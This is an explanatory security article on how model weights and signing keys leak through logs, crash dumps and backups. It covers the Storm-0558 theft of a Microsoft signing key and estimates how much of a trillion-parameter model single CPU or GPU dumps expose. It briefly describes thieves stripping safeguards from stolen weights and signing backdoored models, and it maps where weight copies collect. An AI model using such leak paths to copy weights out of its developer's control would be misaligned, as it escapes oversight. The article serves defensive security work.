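# Keeping model weights and signing keys out of logs, crash dumps and other debugging data

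## Weights, signing keys and the copies that debugging leaves behind

When software fails, engineers look for the cause in diagnostic data such as logs, crash dumps, traces and performance profiles. A log is a running list of messages that a program writes as it works. A crash dump, usually called a core dump on Linux, is a file holding some or all of a program's memory at the moment it failed. Engineers value these files because they preserve details that nobody knew in advance would matter, but this also means they can preserve data that nobody wanted to keep, such as a password that was in memory when the program stopped.

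The files seldom stay on the computers where the failure happened. Live services and training jobs run in a production environment, a group of computers that few employees can access. Engineers usually examine failures in a debugging environment, where more people have accounts and the rules are looser so that they can get work done. When a crash dump leaves production, the restrictions there no longer protect its contents.

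At a company that develops AI models, those contents can include two very valuable things, model weights and signing keys.

### What a thief gains from model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) named only two other things a thief would need to run the model: computing power and the model's architecture, the fixed plan by which the numbers combine. Neither is much of a barrier, because the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and running a model is cheap. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

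A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Anthropic could find and ban people who had misused its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons work, partly because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains this for models whose developers publish the weights, and Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, made the same point about stolen weights. Thiergart added that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

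According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Defences have improved since, but not to the top of RAND's five-level security scale. In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) defines level three as 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which do not extend to the most capable state intelligence services.

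### What a thief gains from a signing key

Engineers use "secret" to mean any short value that grants access or authority, such as a key, a password or an access token. A signing key is a private cryptographic key whose signatures prove that a token, program or file comes from the key's owner. Anyone may hold the matching public key and use it to check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

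AI developers use signing keys to vouch for the models they release. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC Catalog so that customers can confirm who published the files and that they haven't been altered since. The method follows a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Just before publication, a tool computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. The customer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

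Someone who steals that key can sign files as the owner, though they learn nothing about the model from it. They can plant a hidden behaviour in the weights, compute new hashes, sign a new manifest and distribute the result, and every customer's check will pass. Keys that sign access tokens are even more directly dangerous. The group that stole one from Microsoft used it to forge tokens and read other people's email.

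The owner of an exposed key can rotate it, which means replacing it with a new key and no longer accepting the old one. The owner can also revoke the key or its certificate, which means declaring it invalid before its planned expiry. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that signs or decrypts with a key without releasing it, which keeps the key out of ordinary memory.

### A model of one trillion parameters

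Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers) on 1,024 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and signs the released files with one key. The model is large but not extreme for 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the expected size of its weights at about 1.4 TB when compressed to roughly half a byte per parameter.

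Training usually handles weights at 2 bytes each, which makes 2 TB for the example. The GPUs have to hold a good deal more than that. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked through this very case, a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, for Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights after each step). Per parameter they counted:

- 2 bytes for the weight;
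- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which the current step pushes it;
- 12 bytes for the optimizer: a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, a 4-byte running average of past gradients and a 4-byte running average of their squares.

That comes to 16 bytes, or 16 TB across the job. Their method divides this data equally among the GPUs, so each holds about 16 GB. A shard is the part of a model's weights held by one processor or stored in one file. Here, each GPU's shard of the 2-byte weights is about 2 GB.

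Long training jobs fail often, so they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model, usually with the extra data needed to resume training. A resumable checkpoint can leave out the gradients, because the next step computes new ones. That leaves 2 + 12 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the example. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure per parameter for large models, and *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports a 13.8 TB checkpoint for a real trillion-parameter model.

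The figure depends on the software. The training system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) saves only the 4-byte weights and the two averages, about 12 bytes per parameter, and rebuilds the 2-byte weights after loading. Removing the weights file from a 14-byte checkpoint doesn't make it harmless, because the "optimizer data" includes a complete copy of the weights, at higher precision than the copy in use.

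### How a key travels from memory to a backup

If the company keeps its signing key in an encrypted file instead of an HSM, the program that signs a release has to read the file, decrypt it and convert the text into the large numbers that the algorithm needs. Memory may then hold several copies of the key, including text in an input buffer and decoded numbers in the cryptographic library. At least one copy has to stay readable while the program is signing.

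Ordinary library code then makes more copies of the secret. Joining two strings or passing one to another function may create a duplicate that the programmer never sees, and some languages offer no reliable way to erase it. *Cryptoscope* (2025) points out that a Java program cannot overwrite a string, so a secret stored in one remains in memory until the garbage collector reclaims the space.

Suppose the disk fills up and the program fails halfway through. An error handler may print the program's startup settings, and if the key was one of them, it is now in the log as plain text. The operating system may also write a crash dump, which can include buffers that the program had finished using but not cleared. Code that would have wiped the key at the end never runs.

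An automatic collector copies the log and the dump to the debugging environment. An engineer attaches the dump to a fault report. That night a backup system copies both. The company can try scrubbing, which means removing or masking the sensitive content in diagnostic data, but it has to find every copy first. Each copy may also have its own retention period, the time a system keeps a file before deleting it, so the fault report can be kept for years after the original is deleted. If the backup is encrypted, destroying the decryption key makes it unreadable without the need to locate each file. This is called cryptographic erasure, and it doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

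*Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) cites a file-transfer server on the Solaris operating system that wrote core dumps containing passwords to a directory open to anonymous downloads. It also notes that "Dr. Watson", a Windows crash reporter, could send application memory to an outside vendor.

### How long secrets survive in memory

The second step, unseen copying, is the hardest to observe from outside, and the best early evidence for it comes from the same Stanford group. In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004) built a simulated computer called TaintBochs that attached a marker to every byte of memory. When a password entered from the keyboard or the network, TaintBochs marked its bytes as sensitive, and whenever an instruction copied or combined marked bytes, it marked the result too. The researchers could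 then stop the machine and list every place where the password, or something computed from it, remained. Searching memory for the password's text would have missed many of these places, because the system stored the password in different forms, including keyboard codes and a series of one-character strings.

In one test, researchers typed a password into the Mozilla web browser to log in to Yahoo Mail. After they closed the browser, traces remained in the kernel (the core of the operating system), in the window system's queue of keystrokes and in Mozilla's own strings. In a test of the Apache web server, a small Perl script received a login form and ignored the password, but the full password remained in kernel network and pipe buffers, in Apache's input and output buffers, in Perl's file buffer and in two Perl strings. The text editor Emacs was worse, because its record of recent keystrokes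 included the password and a built-in command would show it on the screen. According to the developer documentation, "some people find this worrysome", but the method recommended there for erasing the password left copies behind.

The standard precaution is to overwrite a secret with zeros after its last use. Optimising compilers from Borland, Microsoft and GNU could delete the overwrite because the program never read that memory again, and a good deal of cryptographic software by experienced programmers had this flaw. A program also cannot clear kernel buffers or prevent a virtual machine from being suspended, which can write all of the machine's memory to disk without the programs running in it detecting this.

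The 2005 study measured how long data stays in memory after a program releases it. On computers that the group and its colleagues used every day, a test program filled memory with 20-byte stamps and then released it, and a scanner counted the remaining stamps once a day. At the start, between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained. After 14 days, the amount ranged from 23 KB on a Linux server to 3 MB on the worst machine. The server still had 7 KB after 28 days, mostly in small gaps that later data never filled. Some stamps remained after a reboot, and on certain laptops some remained after 30 seconds without power.

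These experiments are two decades old and covered a handful of machines, so their numbers should not be applied to a modern data centre. They also measured what stayed in memory, not how often it reached a dump. But the same mechanisms (buffers, string copies and skipped clean-up) are still part of how software works, and the Java problem in *Cryptoscope* is one of them under a newer name. Clearing memory automatically on release is also still a good remedy. When Chow and colleagues made the system do this, data usually disappeared within a second, and most workloads slowed by roughly 1%. That shortens the exposure of old copies but cannot protect a key that is in use at the moment of the crash.

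### How weights make the same journey, and where they differ

Weights spend most of a training run in GPU memory, which an ordinary Linux core dump does not cover. But when a checkpoint is saved, the data normally passes through the CPU's memory on its way to disk, as Wang and colleagues describe. Some systems take a complete snapshot there first and write it out in the background while training continues. If a process crashes before the write finishes, it may leave its shard of the weights in a core dump, depending on how the program allocated the memory.

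Unintended copying happens at this scale too. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training an agent model, reports that each save was duplicating about 940 GiB per machine. Every array in the program was a view of one large shared block, and saving any of them copied the whole block. This is the same problem as Mozilla's strings, some billions of times larger. The engineers found it because it interfered with saving, whereas a stray copy of a 1 KB key would not interfere with anything.

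Most copies of weights, though, are deliberate. The same project saves its model in two forms, a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and about 225 GB of weights for serving and evaluation. A company will have a series of these checkpoints from one run, plus copies of the weights on every group of servers that answers users. By contrast, a signing key needs to exist in only one place, perhaps with a backup.

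| | Signing key | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size in the example | A few kilobytes at most | 2 TB; about 14 TB as a resumable checkpoint |
| Legitimate copies | One, plus perhaps a backup | Many: checkpoints, serving machines, evaluation copies |
| Can the owner make a leaked copy useless? | Yes, by revoking the key, if the software that checks signatures learns of it | No |
| How a thief uses it | Signs altered models, programs or tokens in the owner's name | Runs the model privately, modifies it, removes its safeguards |

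Size also affects how much a thief can do with a fragment. A 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, is built from two secret prime numbers of 128 bytes each. The public key contains their product, so a thief who finds one prime can divide to get the other and rebuild the whole key. The gaps where the Stanford stamps survived were hundreds of bytes long, enough to hold a prime. A core dump from one of the 1,024 training processes would at worst expose that process's 2 GB of weights, about a thousandth of the model. To run the model, the thief would need nearly all the other shards as well, and a checkpoint directory holds them all in one place.

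## The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558 and describes them as a China-based group whose methods fit espionage. That September, the company said the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump. Six months later, it acknowledged that it had not found a dump containing the key.

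The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public record of the case. The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft, some of its competitors and some of the victims. It established in detail what the group did with the key, but not how the group got it.

### A key that outlasted its retirement date

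Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign access tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. An access token is signed data that a service accepts as evidence that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key can make a token for any account it covers, without knowing the user's password or contacting the login system.

Microsoft's staff made such keys by hand at the time. *Secure Identities*, a Microsoft white paper on its later reforms, says an engineer generated a key pair from a secure workstation and then copied the private key into encrypted storage. Microsoft conceded that the engineer could accidentally delete a key, or save or copy it to the wrong place.

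Staff also rarely replaced the keys, and did so by hand. The consumer login system was more than 20 years old. Microsoft had automated key rotation in its newer system for enterprise accounts (those of companies, governments and other organisations) and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not yet done so. It planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, then postponed this when work to harden the consumer key systems ran into difficulties. In the same year it had a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, and it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. Keys can be rotated without an outage if every service has the new key before anyone signs with it. But Microsoft had no safer procedure and no alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were, and the 2016 key was still valid in 2023.

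An expiry date protects against a stolen key only if the software that checks signatures enforces it. Feisty Duck's *Microsoft's compromised private key* reports a finding by the security company Wiz that the certificate matching the key had expired in 2021. Services kept accepting the key's signatures for two more years.

### How the forged tokens came to light

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems. The next day, a custom alert they had nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log of every access to mailbox items, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought one.

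Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on the company's early advice and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, in case the attackers were stealing tokens from them. On 26 June, Microsoft found the real cause. The tokens had valid signatures from the 2016 key, but Microsoft's login system had never issued them.

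Storm-0558 used forged tokens to reach accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its targets included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

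Microsoft invalidated the key and cleared cached data so that tokens already in circulation would stop working. It then saw the group try to make new tokens, fail, and turn to phishing. Because the login system no longer used the key, any new signature made with it had to be a forgery, which made the group's activity easier to trace.

### Why a consumer key opened enterprise mail

Consumer and enterprise accounts had separate login systems with separate signing keys, so a stolen consumer key should not have given access to a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to September 2018, when Microsoft began publishing both systems' public keys in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.

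A service that receives a token must verify the signature with the matching public key, then confirm that this key belongs to the login system responsible for the account. A token for a State Department mailbox signed with a consumer key passes the first check but should fail the second.

Microsoft gave its developers a library that made only the first check. The company updated the documentation to explain the second check but did not add it to the code. When Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, moved to the shared list of keys in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made both checks and added none of their own. From then on, the service would accept a request for enterprise mail signed with a consumer key.

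The key therefore became more powerful six years after Microsoft made it. If Storm-0558 already had the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it presumably opened only consumer accounts until an unrelated software change made it work on government accounts too. Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered this, and guesses that it did so by trial and error. Wiz concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many other kinds of application. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group directly, that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online.

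### Microsoft's two accounts of the theft

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced the end of its technical investigation and published a chain of events. A consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump. Microsoft's software removes sensitive data from such dumps, but a race condition (a fault that depends on exact timing) allowed the key to remain, and nobody noticed. Engineers moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where a credential scanner also missed the key. Storm-0558 then took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

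Microsoft said it had no logs of the group copying the dump, because its retention policies had not preserved them, and called this route "the most probable mechanism". Press coverage was less careful. For example, ITPro's headline, *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*, presented the dump's role as fact. The Stack later quoted an admirer who had called Microsoft's post "top notch" and a new standard for openness about security incidents.

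Microsoft had no crash dump containing the key. Its post implied that it had one and lacked only a record of the dump's theft. On 12 March 2024, the company added a correction at the top of the post.

| | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crash dump | A crash in April 2021 produced a dump containing the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| The race condition | It allowed the key to be in the dump | It affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key was in it |
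| Moving dumps to the corporate network | Consistent with the standard debugging process | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened; prohibited now |
| Credential scanning | It missed the key, and Microsoft has fixed the fault | Investigators have found further limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them |
| How the group got the key | Most probably from the dump, through an engineer's account | Leading hypothesis: "operational errors" let key material out, and the group read it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account |

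In the first version, Microsoft used the race condition to explain why a dump that should have been clean still had the key in it. The second version drops that explanation without replacing it, so even someone who accepts that such a dump existed has no published reason why the key would have survived the removal of sensitive data. Microsoft had also listed the race condition among the faults it had repaired, as the one that let the key into crash dumps, but by its later account the repair fixed something else. The claim that a scanner missed the key has a similar problem, since nobody can show this without first showing that the key was there.

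Microsoft's leading hypothesis is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the Board's report that Microsoft decided, soon after the September post, that the crash-dump theory was no more probable than other theories. Both can be true if the key might have reached the debugging environment in some other form, such as a log or a copied file, but the correction doesn't name one.

The evidence for the break-in through the engineer is stronger. Microsoft bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in April 2020. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, who then received Microsoft credentials and used them on that device. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it to enter the corporate network as that employee. Between April and August 2021, the group had access to internal documents, and Microsoft judged that it was looking for material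 on identity systems and on the management of Microsoft's Azure cloud. No direct evidence connects this intrusion to the theft of the key. Microsoft thinks the two are related because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network.

### Forty-six hypotheses and a late correction

After the discovery in June 2023, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key. They ranged from an insider who stole it while it was being made to an adversary with a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

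Nine months later, Microsoft was still investigating and was searching its network for copies of the key. It had found no evidence of a break-in to the signing system or of a malicious insider. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It was also unresolved whether the group had taken other keys at the same time.

The failure to find a crash dump containing the key is weak evidence against the crash-dump theory, because a dump made in 2021 could have been deleted long before anyone looked for it. But it doesn't support the theory, which Microsoft had presented as a finding.

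The Board was particularly critical of how long the correction took. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that it had realised soon after publication that the September post was inaccurate. Microsoft regarded the errors as "not material". When the Board asked in writing about an update, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024, it promised an update soon, and it published the correction a week later, more than six months after the original post.

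The Board disagreed that the errors were immaterial, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't be sure that the same method won't work again, and so can't tell its customers that it has closed the gap. For six months, Microsoft's customers judged their own risk believing that the company had found and fixed the cause.

### Which lessons survive without the crash dump

Companies should keep signing keys out of crash dumps, but this case doesn't prove that, even though it is the lesson people usually draw from it. Several other failures would have mattered just as much if the key had leaked another way, for example if an insider had kept a copy in 2016.

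Microsoft's clearest mistake was to stop rotating its signing keys. The Board found that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for ageing keys, though an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Rotation would not necessarily have prevented a theft. On Microsoft's original timeline, if the key had been replaced in March 2021, the new key would have been in the signing system when it crashed in April, and the group could have stolen that one instead. But the group could not have used the new key in May 2023 unless Microsoft had also left it in service for two years. The Board suggested monthly rotation.

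It is also proved that the enterprise mail system was missing a check, and this accounts for the worst of the damage. If the system had rejected consumer signatures, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer. The 503 personal accounts would still have been exposed, because a consumer key was supposed to work on those.

Microsoft also had no way to recognise tokens that it had not issued. Google had rebuilt its login system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and dozens of other companies that Google's analysts have linked to Storm-0558. Where possible, Google now records each token it issues and checks for that record when the token is used. A forged token has no record, even if its signature is valid. Cloud providers cannot extend this check to outside services that rely on their logins,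 but Exchange Online belonged to Microsoft, so Microsoft could have used it there. The Board described another precaution, in which the provider adds proprietary data to its genuine tokens and treats a token without that data as a possible forgery. A capable attacker might learn to copy the data, so this precaution is more useful for detecting forged tokens than for blocking them.

Microsoft's key also covered far too much. It worked for every consumer account and, because of the missing check, essentially every mailbox on Exchange Online. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys for its users and derives narrower signing keys from them, and Oracle requires a key pair for each customer, so a thief who steals one of those keys gets one customer's data at most.

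Nearly every theory of how Storm-0558 got the key implies that Microsoft failed to store it safely. Microsoft's login system had not issued the tokens, and its investigators obtained the malware that the group used to sign them, so the group almost certainly had the key itself rather than tricking Microsoft's servers into signing for it. If Microsoft had generated the key in an HSM and kept it there, no copy could have ended up in a crash dump or a backup, or been taken by an insider. Of the hypotheses that the Board named, only a quantum computer would still have worked, because it would calculate the private key from the public one.

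After the State Department raised the alarm, Microsoft could not work out how or when the key was stolen because it lacked the logs. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

The other precautions depend on the debugging route. Removing keys from crash dumps and forbidding engineers to move dumps out of production would have prevented this theft only if the key left in a dump. Scanning the debugging environment would have helped only if the key ended up there. Better checks on newly acquired companies are an intermediate case, because the compromise of the engineer was a real failure, as the Board found, but may have had nothing to do with the key.

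These precautions are still worth taking. Microsoft conceded in its correction that its rules once allowed dumps to leave the signing environment and that its scanners had limitations. Both were weaknesses whether or not Storm-0558 exploited them. The Stanford experiments with passwords in memory are better evidence than the Microsoft case that dumps can contain secrets. The Microsoft case is an example of a large company that suspected a key had leaked through a dump but lacked the records to confirm it or rule it out.

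### What Microsoft has changed since

In July 2023, before it had offered any public theory of the theft, Microsoft revoked all the keys that had been active and issued new ones from the hardened system it used for enterprise accounts. Neowin's *Microsoft offers more info on how Chinese hackers got access to government* quotes the company's view that these improvements would disrupt the methods it believed the hackers could have used. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Unsure How Chinese Hackers Stole MSA Key to Breach U.S. Agencies* reports that Microsoft said at the time that it was still investigating how the key was stolen.

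In November 2023, Microsoft announced a broader plan, a company-wide security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft said in its white paper that it aimed to keep all signing keys in HSMs and would soon rotate them at least every four weeks. It planned to run the signing software under confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. It also planned to block backups and automatic crash dumps on the systems that manage the keys. Blocking crash dumps goes further than scrubbing keys from them, because the system never writes the dumps.

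Microsoft has since reported completing much of this:

- **September 2024:** Microsoft said that its consumer and enterprise login systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys in its managed HSM service, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. This covered its public cloud and its US government clouds.
- **April 2025:** The consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines and the enterprise service was on its way, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).
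- **November 2025:** About 95% of the virtual machines that sign enterprise tokens had moved, as Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* records. Standard libraries were checking more than 94% of enterprise tokens within Microsoft, which addresses the mistake that exposed enterprise mail.
- **June 2026:** Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, listed enterprise token signing among the services already running under confidential computing, according to Converge Digest's *Inside the Confidential Computing Summit* (2026).

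All of these figures come from Microsoft. They describe a much stronger design than the one in place when the 2016 key was stolen, though some of the work is less advanced. By November 2025, Microsoft had divided up many, but not all, types of signing key so that each covered less. It required security logs to be kept for two years, while about 72% of its services fully met its standard logging format. In its April 2025 announcement, Microsoft confirmed that key rotation is automatic but didn't give the interval, so the announcement doesn't show whether it has reached its four-week target. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target state by July 2026 and three more were close. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025.

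None of these updates establishes how Storm-0558 took the key. In April 2025, almost two years after the discovery, Microsoft wrote that its changes would help against the attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used". SecurityWeek described the same changes as meant to block the tactic behind the theft, although nobody had established what the tactic was. Microsoft's *Securing our future*, published in July 2026, doesn't mention Storm-0558, and the company appears to have published no finding since on how the key was taken or whether the group took other keys with it.

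## Listing the places where copies can remain

Nine months after it discovered the theft, Microsoft was still searching its own network for copies of the stolen key. A company can shorten such a search by keeping an inventory of every place where a copy could be. Each entry should record what the place can hold, what creates the files there, who can read them and how long they last. The company also needs the inventory to check whether its rules on scrubbing, access and deletion cover all of these places.

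File size is a good way to start sorting. A signing key fits in almost any file, including a log, but a 1 MB file can hold only half a million of the example's trillion weights. Small files can still endanger the model, because a log line may contain an access token for the storage where the company keeps its checkpoints.

### How often training jobs fail

In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted about 55,000 incidents among the 778,135 language-model training jobs that the company's platform ran over three months. About 46,000 were faults, and in the rest, engineers stopped a job on purpose to change its code or data. Large jobs stop especially often. One job on 1,000 GPUs, almost the size of the running example, went through 28 runs in ten days.

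The largest jobs are interrupted more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes, which is more than the larger size alone would explain. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each network link lasted five years on average, the first link failure in a cluster of that size would probably come within half an hour.

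With eight GPUs per server, the example would have about 26 unexpected interruptions in a 90-day run at the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The rate for ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job includes planned restarts, and at that rate the example would start about 250 times.

Many interruptions leave no dump. In ByteDance's largest category, with 19,968 incidents, the job reported an error from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The training program often receives such an error as an ordinary Python error, writes a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running) to the log, and exits without a core dump. In another 5,567 incidents, the machine ran out of CPU memory, which Linux normally handles by killing a process with a signal that produces no dump. Jobs also hung (stopped making progress without crashing) 5,506 times. When a job hangs, ByteDance's software collects stack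 traces from all the training processes and uploads them for analysis.

If the machines keep core dumps, one network fault could produce a dump from every process in a training job. A watchdog timeout occurs when a process waits too long for data from other GPUs. In PyTorch, the most common training framework, the watchdog can then abort the process. Other processes are usually waiting for the same exchange, so they may abort at almost the same moment. Meta attributed 9% of the interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to watchdog timeouts.

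### What a CPU core dump contains

Linux writes a core dump when certain signals end a process. According to the Linux manual page *core(5)*, the dump by default includes the process's ordinary working memory but leaves out mapped files, which the program reads in place as if they were memory. A dump therefore exposes a weights file if the program loaded it into working memory, but usually not if the program mapped it.

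Working memory also includes environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Engineers often use them to pass in passwords and access tokens, so a dump can expose a secret that the program never used.

Checkpoints also bring weights into CPU memory, and ByteDance's system can save one at every training step. Each process copies its part of the training state into CPU memory and sends a second copy to a process on another machine, in case the first machine fails. In the example, such a process would have its own 14 GB and another process's 14 GB in CPU memory. Its core dump could include 0.2% of the model, along with the optimizer data.

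Many Linux machines pass their dumps to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. According to its manual page *coredump.conf(5)*, systemd by default compresses each dump, accepts up to 32 GB per dump, and deletes old dumps when their total size exceeds a limit of at most 4 GiB. Arch Linux's *systemd-coredump(8)* says that systemd also deletes dumps after a few days regardless of their total size, but that the log entry about the crash, which can include a stack trace, follows a separate schedule. Many jobs run in containers, which are isolated packages of a program and the files it needs. Systemd saves a container's dump on the host machine, so deleting the container doesn't delete the dump.

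An administrator can easily be wrong about whether a machine keeps dumps. Setting the maximum size to zero may not prevent them, because Linux doesn't apply this limit when it passes dumps to another program. Systemd's program checks the limit itself, but a collector that the company wrote may not. Debian's *COREDUMP.md* explains that systemd removes the limit for all programs when the machine starts and relies on one machine-wide setting to turn dumps off. Anyone who later changes that setting, perhaps to investigate one program, may turn on dumps for all of them. Even when systemd is configured to keep no dumps, it normally writes each one to disk briefly to extract a stack trace. The inventory should record what each type of machine does when someone crashes a test program on it.

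### What a GPU core dump contains

A separate kind of dump captures GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* describes a CUDA feature that saves the state of a GPU when a program on it faults. The feature is off by default, but once an engineer turns it on, it saves all the memory it can access unless configured otherwise. On a training machine, the dump includes weights, gradients, optimizer data and the current batch of training data. On a machine that serves users, it can include their prompts.

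Full GPU dumps should be much rarer than CPU dumps. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025), a guide for users of the model-serving software vLLM, calls a full dump of a large model impractical because it would take up hundreds of gigabytes. It recommends settings that leave out GPU memory, and advises against enabling GPU dumps in production because doing so slows programs down. Hardware errors don't trigger GPU dumps, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

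GPU dumps are most likely when engineers are chasing stubborn bugs, which are common in big training jobs. The dumps work reliably for illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't. ByteDance recorded 62 of these in one month in its jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, and traced 41 of them to its engineers' code. An engineer can also request a dump without a crash. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how to set this up for a program that has hung.

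When a GPU fault triggers a dump, the CPU process normally writes one too. You found that the CPU dump contained little useful information and was hard to analyse, so the engineer gets a second sensitive file for almost no benefit.

GPU dumps are also hard to find later. By default, CUDA puts them in the program's working directory, which on a cluster may be a network folder that the whole project can read. NVIDIA's debugger manual gives a default name ending in ".nvcudmp", while its programming reference gives one beginning with "core.cuda". Engineers can also choose their own names and locations, and You suggests a permanent directory because a failed job's container may disappear along with its files. Opening a dump doesn't require a GPU, so an engineer could copy it to a laptop and examine it there.

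### How much of the model one dump holds

If the example's training job splits its state evenly over 1,024 GPUs, a full dump of one GPU holds that GPU's 2 GB shard, or 0.1% of the model. In practice this is a minimum, because with this kind of split a GPU has to gather a whole layer from the other GPUs before it can compute with that layer. If the model had 100 equal layers, a dump taken just after the GPU gathered one would contain another 20 GB, or 1% of the model.

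Replication further raises the share of the weights that each GPU holds. Large jobs usually train several copies of the model side by side on different data and combine the results after each step. Wan and colleagues tested a 256-billion-parameter model with 64 copies, each spread across 128 GPUs. If the example also used 128 GPUs per copy, it would have eight copies, and each GPU would hold about 16 GB of weights. A thief would then need 128 dumps, one for each part of the model, instead of 1,024, and could take each part from any of eight GPUs.

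Serving the finished model is a much greater risk. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights take up 1 TB and fit on one machine with eight large GPUs.

| Arrangement | Weights on one GPU | Share of the model | Dumps needed for all of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, one copy split over 1,024 GPUs | 2 GB | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| Training, eight copies, each split over 128 GPUs | 16 GB | 0.8% | 128, from 16 machines |
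| Serving, one copy on eight GPUs | 125 GB | 12.5% | 8, from one machine |

The last row assumes that a separate process runs each GPU. If only one process crashes, its dump contains an eighth of the model. But GPUs that work together often map parts of each other's memory, and You warns that when one program exits, the others may fault when they try to use memory that is gone. One crash could therefore leave dumps from several or all of the eight GPUs.

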